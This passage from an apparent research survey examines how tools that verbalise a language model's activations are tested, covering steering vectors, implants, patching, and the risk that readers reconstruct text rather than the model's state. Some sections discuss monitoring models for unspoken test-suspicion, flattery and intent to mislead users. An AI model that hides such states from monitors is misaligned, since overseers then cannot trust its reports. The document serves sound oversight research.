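|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vector | The concept vector alone | The concept's label | The reader can put this direction into words |
| Edited activation | An activation with the vector added | The concept's label | The reader can find the concept among everything else the activation encodes |
| Patch prediction | The patched-in vector and the place it goes | The model's actual output after the patch | The reader can predict the edit's effect |

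In the bare-vector test, the target model computes nothing from the vector, so a reader can do well by mapping directions to words correctly, even if the model never uses those directions. The patch-prediction test does depend on what the model computes. Its answer key is the model's output, so a mislabeled concept can't make the key wrong.

### Naming a steering vector

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, ran the bare-vector test with several readers, using concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. Their own reader works by activation inversion, which means going backward from a direction to a text that produces it. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text x that scores highly for a given direction v:

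s(v, x) = highest value of cos( v, h(t) ) over the tokens t of x

Here h(t) is the original model's activation at layer 42. This reader produces examples of a concept rather than descriptions of it. Given the vector for calls to action, it produced sentences such as "Discover the wave impact now!", while an NLA described marketing copy. Its training included activations from web text and directions from a sparse autoencoder, but no steering vectors.

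For each concept, De Schamphelaere and colleagues averaged the layer-42 activations over 48 texts that express it, subtracted the average over 48 texts that don't, and scaled the result to length 1. A language model then read eight texts from each reader and chose the concept from a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The choice of wrong options is important here. AxBench sorts its concepts into three genres (text, code and math), and all the concepts in a genre share the same concept-free texts. Vectors from one genre therefore resemble each other, with a median cosine similarity of 0.73. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part g that the whole genre shares and a part c specific to the concept, with all these parts at right angles and the specific parts equally long. The similarity between two vectors is then

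‖g‖² / ( ‖g‖² + ‖c‖² ) = 0.73

so the shared part makes up 73% of the squared length. If the wrong options came from other genres, a reader could succeed by recognizing the shared part alone. De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore took all nine wrong options from the same genre as the right one.

| Source of the eight texts | Text (334 concepts) | Code (128) | Math (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% |
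| NLA | 92.8% | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 48.4% | 23.7% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| The model's own writing under steering | 85.6% | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| Other texts labeled with the concept | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% |

For the lens, the judge read a short summary of the ten highest-ranked words instead of eight texts. The 3-point gap between activation inversion and the NLA on text concepts could be due to chance (p = 0.06). On 119 vectors for personality traits and other behaviors, which came from optimization rather than subtraction, the NLA scored 85.7% and activation inversion scored 83.7%.

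In one control, the same model without training scored only 19.5% on text concepts when given the same injected vector, so the skill comes almost entirely from training. In a second, shuffled control, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the judge texts written for a different vector. The judge then chose the original target in 0% of cases and the other vector's concept in 97%, so it was evidently following the texts, and the texts depended on the vector.

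The bottom row of the table gives the judge's accuracy on real texts, which shows how much of the failure is not due to the reader. The judge identified math concepts from real texts only half the time, so a reader that scores 50% on math does as well as real examples. It almost always identified text concepts from real texts. The judge also sometimes misses a concept that the reader got right. For "structured lists", all 64 of the inversion reader's samples were lists, but their items were about politics, and the judge based its answer on that topic.

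Naming a vector is also different from predicting its effect. On text concepts, activation inversion identified more vectors than the model's writing under steering did, so some vectors have a readable label but a less recognizable effect. The comparison depends on steering strength, and doubling the strength raised the steered model's score to 88.9%.

Example texts have the advantage that anyone can run them through the original model and check how well their activations match the vector. But a good match doesn't confirm every word. In one case where the inversion reader correctly named Indonesia, the match was strongest at the word "at" and close to zero at "Indonesia".

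### Why a bare vector is an odd input

An NLA learns from whole activations, and a concept vector isn't one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how NLAs cope with combinations of activations that they never encountered in training. They used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" and built the vector

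h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

When activations were taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions from NLAs for four open models mentioned the missing word, here "queen". Almost none mentioned the word whose activation was subtracted. In analogies where descriptions of the equivalent of "woman" alone never mentioned the answer, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still did, so the result wasn't just association with one of the added words.

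This is good evidence that NLAs respond sensibly to vector arithmetic, but these combinations are closer to natural activations than a concept vector is. Their weights are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, so the sum keeps one copy of whatever all activations have in common, while the weights in a concept vector add up to 0 and the common part cancels. The high NLA score on AxBench suggests that losing the common part is often not a problem, though it could still explain some of the failures.

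### Finding a concept in a full activation

Adding the vector to an ordinary activation restores the common part, but the concept then has to compete with everything else the activation encodes. Suppose the vector is at right angles to the activation and r times as long. The cosine similarity between the sum and the concept vector is

r / √(1 + r²)

The similarity is 0.71 if the vector and the activation are equally long, and 0.20 if the vector is a fifth as long as the activation. Injection strength therefore largely determines how hard this test is, although it is irrelevant to an oracle reading a bare vector.

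In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) applied this test to NLAs of Qwen3-8B. They made vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them at layer 12 to every token of 48 web documents. In the standard setting, the added vector's length equals the median activation length at that layer, which makes it a strong implant. Another model then judged whether the NLA's description was noticeably about the concept.

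The standard NLA was trained only on layer 24, but it named the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. At layer 12 it received the document's activation plus the vector, before later layers had processed either, so a correct answer shows only that the NLA can pick out what the researchers added. By layer 24, twelve more layers could have built on the implant or suppressed it, so a correct answer is better evidence that the concept remained part of the model's state. An NLA that received layers 8 to 35 together did better on this test, which Bazzani and Mossing don't find surprising, since its input included the layer with the implant.

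A higher implant score doesn't always mean a better reader, so a researcher who chose between NLAs by implant score alone could pick the wrong one for other purposes. The implant score rose over most of the NLAs' training, but two other scores peaked early and then fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. One measured whether descriptions revealed when a book was written, and the other whether they mentioned a plausible method behind the model's answer to a math problem. When Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that rewarded true claims about the text, the claims became more accurate but the implant score fell.

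Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an implant whose effect should vary in degree. They wanted to know whether an NLA can reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when its reply doesn't mention this. They subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt that announced a test, and steered the model with the difference in both directions. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward the idea of a test made the NLA's descriptions mention testing more often, and steering away made them mention it less often. This held even for two sets of exam questions on which the model itself never brought up testing.

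Agreement in both directions is stronger evidence than a single correct word. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have picked up the vector itself rather than any change in what the model believed. They also caution that the measure isn't calibrated, so a 20% rate of flagged replies doesn't mean the model puts the chance of a test at 20%.

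### Predicting the effect of a patch

Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of activation patching. Given a typical prompt, "Paris is the capital of", the target model answers "France". They ran the target model on the same sentence about Rome, saved the activations at one token, averaged them over a block of neighboring layers and patched this average into every layer of the block in the Paris run. The answer either changed, for instance to "Italy", or stayed the same, depending on the token and the layers. They balanced the examples so both outcomes were equally common.

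Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and the unrelated Llama-3.1-8B to predict how patches would affect Qwen3-8B's output. Each model received the original prompt, the location of the patch and the patched-in vector. It then had to state whether the patch would change the output and what the output would be.

| Predicting model | Whole answer right | Score for "changed or not" | Output right |
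|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

The middle column is an F1 score, which is 100 for perfect predictions and penalizes both missed changes and false alarms. Training made by far the biggest difference. But Qwen also predicted the effects of its own patches better than Llama did, by about 10 percentage points for the whole answer. The gap was larger for predicting the effect of deleting a hint from the prompt, at 83.4% against 58.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. They use "self-explanation" loosely, since the trained copy explains the original model rather than itself.

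Privileged access, a model's advantage in explaining its own activations, may come mostly from the activations' format. When Li and colleagues had models describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B needed an extra layer to convert the vectors to its own format. It scored 63.9 when this layer started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the layer to align the two models' activations. So a model seems to explain vectors well when they resemble its own activations, as its own vectors naturally do. This would still give the model a practical advantage in explaining its own vectors, but not a special view of how it works.

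A correct prediction can also have a simpler explanation. A tool that detects "Rome" in the vector can supply "Italy" from general knowledge, and it can learn in training which layers and tokens usually matter. A correct prediction would not show whether a patch works by a natural route, either. In Liu and Chen's planted-pathway experiments, many edits gave the expected answer through units that no natural run had activated, and a tool could predict all of those answers without any information about the route.

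### From rabbit to mouse

Researchers can also run the test backward with an NLA, because its reconstructor turns text into activations. They can change a word in a description, convert the change into a vector and add it to the model's activations. If the description reflects something the model uses, the model's behavior should change to match.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

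Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Then they added this vector at the line break only, scaled to α times the activation's length. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The steering worked only about half the time. Some failures were partial successes, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed.

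The vector might also just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. To address this, a further experiment used a system prompt that said even numbers would earn a reward, then had the user ask for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention the answer, it must have worked through something closer to the model's view of the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behavior, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

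These edits test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. If someone wrote a description of a rabbit by hand and changed it to a mouse, the reconstructor might produce an equally effective vector, even though no verbalizer had read the model's state. Comparing that edit with an edit to the verbalizer's description would show how much the original description contributed. A successful edit supports only the part of the description that changed. Other parts can be wrong, and the NLA's descriptions of this couplet also referred to a line that was never in the prompt.

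### What a wrong answer may mean

If a reader receives the vector for xylophones and describes cooking, the reader may simply be inaccurate. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles tend to guess rather than express uncertainty, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to any question. On one test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up the information without using it in its answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a concept's presence in an activation and an oracle's ability to put it into words.

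A reader can also lack a concept because its training data lacked it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, compare trained readers to a lossy database, a compressed store that drops what was rare in the original data. In their alternative, which needs no training, a language model agent searches 26 million stored activations for those most similar to the one under study and reads the texts they came from. This method found more of the main concepts in a passage than an activation oracle did. It did badly at first on summaries of US bills because few of the stored activations came from legal texts. Adding more fixed the problem, whereas a trained reader would have to be retrained.

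The fault may lie in the vector instead. Bazzani and Mossing also began with xylophones as a concept, but dropped it because its vector didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. A reader that failed to find xylophones in that vector might have been right. Such screening keeps bad labels out of the answer key, but it limits the test to concepts with an obvious effect on the model's writing. A vector that passes can still carry something besides its intended concept, like the AxBench vectors of Xenos and colleagues that had absorbed the topic of their examples.

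Finally, the input may be unlike anything the reader was trained on. It can come from an unfamiliar layer, have the wrong length for a reader that is sensitive to length, or lack the part that natural activations share. But Bazzani and Mossing's NLA found implants more easily at layers it had never been trained on, so the familiar layer is not always best.

A few extra runs can narrow down why the reader missed the concept. If steering the model with the vector doesn't make it write about xylophones, the vector's label is doubtful. If it does, the researcher can add the vector to an ordinary activation, which restores the part that activations share, and run the reader again. If the reader now names the concept, it probably failed earlier because it was given the vector alone. If it still fails, the researcher can try a natural activation from a text about xylophones. Failure on that activation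 suggests a problem with the reader, but success is harder to interpret, because the reader may have recovered the word from the text rather than from the model's processing of it.

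## Whether a correct explanation comes from the model or from the reader

Suppose a model reads "The currency of the United States is" and a reader, given an activation from that run, answers "dollar". The activation may have encoded the answer the model was about to give. But most readers are language models too, so they can reach the right answer in other ways. A reader can recover the input text from the activation and complete the sentence itself, which is text inversion. It can recover only the country and the request for its currency, then work out the answer. Or it can write whatever its training examples made likely for texts of this kind.

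A reader that got its answer in any of these ways would still answer "dollar" if the model were about to say "euro". To find out where an answer comes from, researchers need questions for which the model's state indicates a different answer from the reader's own best guess, and many tests of readers contain none.

### Answering without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained models to predict the effects of patches, checked whether a popular set of test questions requires activations. Each question concerns a fact, such as a country's currency. The target model reads a text that mentions the country, and the reader has to name the currency. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a reader to answer questions about activations,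 much like an activation oracle. For comparison, they gave the same language model the question and the original text, but no activations.

They also did text inversion explicitly, training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations. Then they had Llama answer the questions from the recovered text, with its mistakes left in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

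| What the reader had to name | LIT, from activations | Original text only | Recovered text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| The country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| An athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| An athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| The company behind a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| The constellation a star belongs to | 41 | 43 | 42 |

Each column averages 64%. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though Li and colleagues patched each activation into every layer in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. With a second model, Ministral-8B, the original text alone averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

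A reader could score this well just by recovering the text, so the questions can't be used to tell whether a reader has access to anything more, though the scores don't prove that LIT recovers the text. LIT beat the text on both athlete questions, which might reflect something extra in the activations. It might also reflect the scoring, which looked for the answer in the first 20 tokens and so penalized models that hadn't learned to be brief from LIT's training. LIT kept its lead on both athlete questions when both methods used only layer 15, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they write that inversion always wins there.

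### Facts that only one model has learned

Li and colleagues then gave the target model information that the reader lacked. They invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained the target model on these texts. Each person had a country of origin and five favorites, such as a food and a sport. In the first version, these attributes fitted the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes.

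LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. The drop suggests that the 72% came mostly from guessing a country from a name. As further support, when the reader received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

The zero in the third version is weaker evidence, because the reader had to produce made-up words it had never encountered. Li and colleagues therefore trained the reader on invented people as well, with at most ten values for each attribute. LIT now averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. But when they applied readers trained this way to an ordinary Llama model that had never encountered the invented people, LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%.

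A reader choosing among a few values will sometimes guess right, so their claim that a faithful reader would have scored zero on the ordinary model is too strict. But if the earlier scores had depended on the target model's knowledge, they should have fallen when the target lacked it. They didn't, so the answers probably came from the reader's own knowledge and from guessing. The activations may also have contained little relevant information, because a linear probe trained on them averaged only 25%.

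### How AObench limits text inversion

Different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so a good enough reader could always recover the prompt from them. A benchmark can't prevent this, but it can include questions that can't be answered from the prompt's text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* takes this approach in AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles released in June 2026, and in new questions for training the oracles.

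Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the training questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Replacing an older set of questions with these raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With several other improvements, the score reached 0.435.

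Some AObench tasks have the oracle name a secret word that the target model avoids saying, or predict the answer the target would give if its reasoning were interrupted. Another task gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that follow different texts, and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that relied only on the words at those positions would fail. It could still pass by text inversion, because attention carries information about the earlier text into those activations, and the oracle could recover the text from them.

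The best check is to compare the oracle directly with a model that reads the text. In one task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. But this comparison favors the oracle, because it was specially trained and the text-only model was not.

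Early in the project, the researchers trained a text-only model on the same objective. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some information, or for comparing models. But someone monitoring a model would learn little more from an oracle than from reading the text.

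AObench's developers also reduced false answers by sampling the oracle ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses, but it would not filter out an answer that the oracle reliably works out from recovered text.

### A multiplication the reader could do itself

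Arithmetic is a good test of whether a reader reports the model's computation or does its own. An experimenter used Qwen2.5-7B's released NLA, which reads layer 20, to try to find out how the model multiplies. Asked for 7 × 24, Qwen wrote 168, one digit per token. Before each digit, the NLA's description mentioned a different multiplication problem whose answer had the right digit in the right place. The problems were 9 × 12 = 108 before the 1, 2 × 8 = 16 before the 6, and 12 × 14 = 168 before the 8.

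Across many multiplications, the substitute's stated result had the same digit as Qwen's answer at that position in 90.5% of cases. When the experimenter shuffled the descriptions, the match fell to 15%, which is above 10% because some digits are more common in products. The description therefore depends on the activation and usually contains the digit Qwen is about to write. But the NLA could have recovered the original problem, multiplied, and made up another problem whose result has the same digit, so the match doesn't show that Qwen solves 9 × 12 as a step toward 168.

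A linear probe at layer 20 predicted the digit correctly only 50.8% of the time, though the right digit was among its top three guesses in 90% of cases. The experimenter took the gap as a sign that the NLA does some of the arithmetic, but the NLA may instead have been reading a digit stored nonlinearly, which a linear probe can't find. The probe was about as confident at layer 5, which is probably too early for Qwen to have computed much, so part of the probe's success may come from the numbers in the question.

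Next, the experimenter changed the digit throughout a description, such as from 6 to 7, and replaced Qwen's activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. Qwen wrote the new digit in only about 5% of cases. Steering with the difference between the rebuilt and original activations produced the new digit in a minority of cases, and usually ruined the output before the digit changed.

A patching experiment by an interpretability researcher at Anthropic helps to explain the failure. The researcher averaged real activations from many multiplications and patched the averages into Qwen's run to change the answer. At layer 20, the patched-in answer was still very unlikely. Its probability rose between layers 22 and 24, and by layer 24 the patch fully determined the answer. Since even real activations barely changed the answer at layer 20, the failed edits are not evidence that the descriptions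 were false. The digit could be present at layer 20 without determining the answer, because later layers can still retrieve the original factors from earlier tokens. But the patching result is evidence against reading the description as an answer that was already fixed at that layer.

Qwen's mistakes are the best evidence in the NLA's favor. When Qwen got a digit wrong, the description matched the wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases (64%) and contained the correct digit in only one. A reader that recovered the problem and multiplied correctly would have produced the correct digits. However, the NLA began as a copy of Qwen, so it may make the same mistakes independently. After Qwen's first wrong digit, the mistake is also part of the text, and the experimenter didn't separate those cases. An NLA trained on layer 24 would allow a cleaner test, in which a researcher could patch in a different answer,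 leave the question unchanged, and check whether the description changed with the answer.

A successful edit wouldn't have settled the matter either. In a test with competition problems, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composites whose smallest member is 561. When researchers corrected those phrases and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

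The description may not have revealed the cause of the mistake, though it seemed to. When the researchers tried such edits on 65 problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with a random other problem's edit corrected 10. The content of the edit hardly mattered, so almost any edit may have been enough to change a wrong answer. Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when the researchers prompted it to invent a description from the problem and the answer alone.

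### Faithfulness claim by claim

A single description can contain different kinds of claims. A description of the model's state just before it writes the first digit of 168 might include "the user asks for a product", "the next digit is 1" and "the model is solving 9 × 12". One claim may be faithful and another false, so it makes more sense to judge each claim separately than to judge the whole description. To be faithful, a claim has to be true of the model's state and depend on that state. A claim about how the model uses the state also has to be correct about that use.

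*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the hidden state determines, and truths about the whole process, including plans and intentions. Each kind of truth needs a different test.

| Question about a claim | Suitable test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the input? | Compare it with the text | True claims about plans or inferences that the text doesn't state |
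| Does it depend on the activation? | Change the activation but keep the nearby words | The reader may recover earlier text or finish the computation itself |
| Does the activation contain this content? | Train a new probe, or use a setting where the content is known | The model may not use the content |
| Does reconstruction depend on it? | Make the claim false and rebuild the activation | The original claim may have been false too |
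| Does the model use the content as described? | Change the state and observe the output | The change may work for some other reason |

Denamganaï also gives a rule for when reading activations can help. The information a monitor reads settles a claim only if the claim holds in every run that would have given the monitor the same information. A transcript settles whether a user asked about trademarks, but it may not settle whether the model plans to mislead the user. Reading activations as well as text can therefore help a monitor, but only with claims that the text leaves open. The questions about currencies and athletes were a poor test of readers because they leave almost nothing open.

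### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The usual score for an NLA measures how well its reconstructor rebuilds the activation, which does not directly answer any of these questions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score measures only whether a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. Their example is a description with one clause about the state responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another about the model deciding to soften bad news.

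The first clause may already be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second clause would not change the score, and replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not either. Changing the activation itself would distinguish these versions of the explanation, because they predict different behavior. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the feature played the role they had assigned it.

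The example with two clauses is hypothetical, but Šekrst and Geld point to a related test in which the developers of NLAs removed single claims from descriptions and measured how much reconstruction suffered. It suffered most when they removed true claims, less when they removed false claims related to the text, and least when they removed unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on closeness to the text rather than truth. True claims still contributed more to the score on average than false ones, though the differences were noisy and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. All the removed claims were about the input, so no one has tested whether claims about the model's own processing affect the score.

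Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and judging a claim about it, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor serves as the judge and scores any description c of an activation h:

score(c) = cos( AR(c), h )

This judge has advantages that no human monitor would have, because it was trained together with the verbalizer and has the real activation for comparison. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The judge ranked the right description higher in all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the alternative was the same description with a single claim changed, such as trademark to copyright, and the judge ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than the 50% expected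 from guessing.

Denamganaï attributes the result to training, which never requires a description to rule out a rival. But the test treats the NLA's own description as true, and for this model most of the NLA's claims about the text are unsupported. If the changed claim was already false, neither version was right. The 60.2% therefore measures how far the score favors the NLA's wording over an altered version, which is only a rough guide to how well the score separates true claims from false ones.

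### NLAs that start from false guesses

Researchers tested how much Claude's guesses in the warm-start examples matter by retraining the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with different examples. In one version, they ended every example with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The NLA learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, the first 12% of that stage, because a fixed phrase takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in every example. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage.

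False statements were much harder to remove. For the most important version, the researchers asked Claude to write related but untrue claims about each text. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 check the NLA's claims against 1,000 new texts. FVE again measures reconstruction.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
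| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that most of a description is true.

The few true parts may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each example, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use.

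Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and its NLA is much less accurate than the one Anthropic trained for Claude Opus 4.6. For the Opus NLA, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a typical error: the text mentions a dynasty, and the NLA adds a king from that dynasty who isn't in the text. They found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

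In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of the method, Anthropic says that its researchers read the descriptions for themes rather than single claims and try to confirm findings by other methods. These precautions are sensible, but they help least with claims about the model's reasoning, where the tool would be most valuable. A false claim of that kind may sound as plausible as an invented king and be much harder to check, because anyone can look for the king in the text.

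### More useful and less accurate at once

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately. One AI judge received only the description and answered questions about the text and about what came next. Another compared each claim in the description with the text, and a third judged the writing.

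For four NLAs that Anthropic has released, the first judge chose the real continuation from ten options at least 96.6% of the time, but the text did not support 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. In one example, the text said that the performer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Such a description still indicates that the text is about someone's real name, which a judge can use to choose the right continuation.

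Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked them during training. As a strict test of usefulness, they used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and measured how much better the judge did with the right description than with the other text's description. This advantage grew during training, so the descriptions were gaining specific information. Unsupported claims and writing errors also increased, and an index combining the two rose with FVE in all three models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

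A claim is "unsupported" here if the text neither states nor implies it, but it may still be true of the model. When an NLA describes Claude's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" before the word appears, this measure could count this correct claim as unsupported. But inferences of this kind can't explain most of the errors, such as the invented names.

Part of the problem may be that the usual score gives no credit for some real information. Activations here have length 1, and for a given description the lowest average squared error a reconstructor can reach is

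2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of them, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), and the error is still 2. The NLA gets no reward for the information.

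Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify which one it came from. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and reduced the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Most claims are still unsupported, and the reward does not require them to be true.

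### A sandbox with known content

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tests single claims by changing them. The quality of a reconstruction is

r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the cosine compares the rebuilt activation with the real one, and the floor is its average value for mismatched pairs. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative lowers r by more than a set threshold. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the change lowers the cosine from 0.92 to 0.90. Then r falls from 0.84 to 0.80, and the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

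The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had an r of 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, and 2.1% at 0.05. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Specific details may also matter a good deal together, even if few of them matter alone. In a separate experiment on 400 NLA descriptions, swapping the names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072.

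Grounding is also different from truth. To compare the two, Dingeto built a sandbox in which the content of every activation is known. A small model reads stories or marketplace scenes made by filling the slots of a template. Some slots come after the point where the activation is taken, so the activation can't contain them. The NLA's explanations still included a confident claim about every slot, with an r between 0.71 and 0.86. For slots after that point, the claims were true no more often than chance. Even for a slot that a probe could read perfectly, they were true 44% to 96% of the time, depending on the run.

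In all five runs with standard training, the NLA also developed what Dingeto calls private codes, false words that the reconstruction depends on. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story takes place in a garden, and the reconstructor learn that "mirror" indicates a garden. The claim about a mirror would then be grounded but false. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. On slots with codes, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded.

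The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't appear to depend on such codes. When Denamganaï had another model reword its descriptions, this caused only 2.1% as much loss as substituting a description of a different conversation. The NLA's false details may arise because it fills in specifics that the activation barely contains. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general topic.

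Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model as well, so that a simple probe can always read chosen content from its activations. In the sandbox, new NLAs then described this content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, 44% to 46% of the chosen words that an NLA mentioned were in the text, compared with 6% without the extra training. The remedy covers only the chosen content, and it can't be applied to a model whose training is finished. It also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the content. Patching the layer barely changed the model's behavior, so an NLA could correctly describe content that a probe can read but that has almost no effect on what the model does.

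## Tests on states produced by text or training

Researchers know what an implant contains because they add it to the model's state from outside. They can also leave the computation alone and study states whose content they know because they told the model what to think about, trained a secret into its weights, or chose a text whose author's native language is on record. They then know less about what any one activation contains than they do with an implant.

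| Source of the known answer | What researchers control | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An implant | The vector, its place and its strength, with the text unchanged | Whether the model would reach or use such a state by itself |
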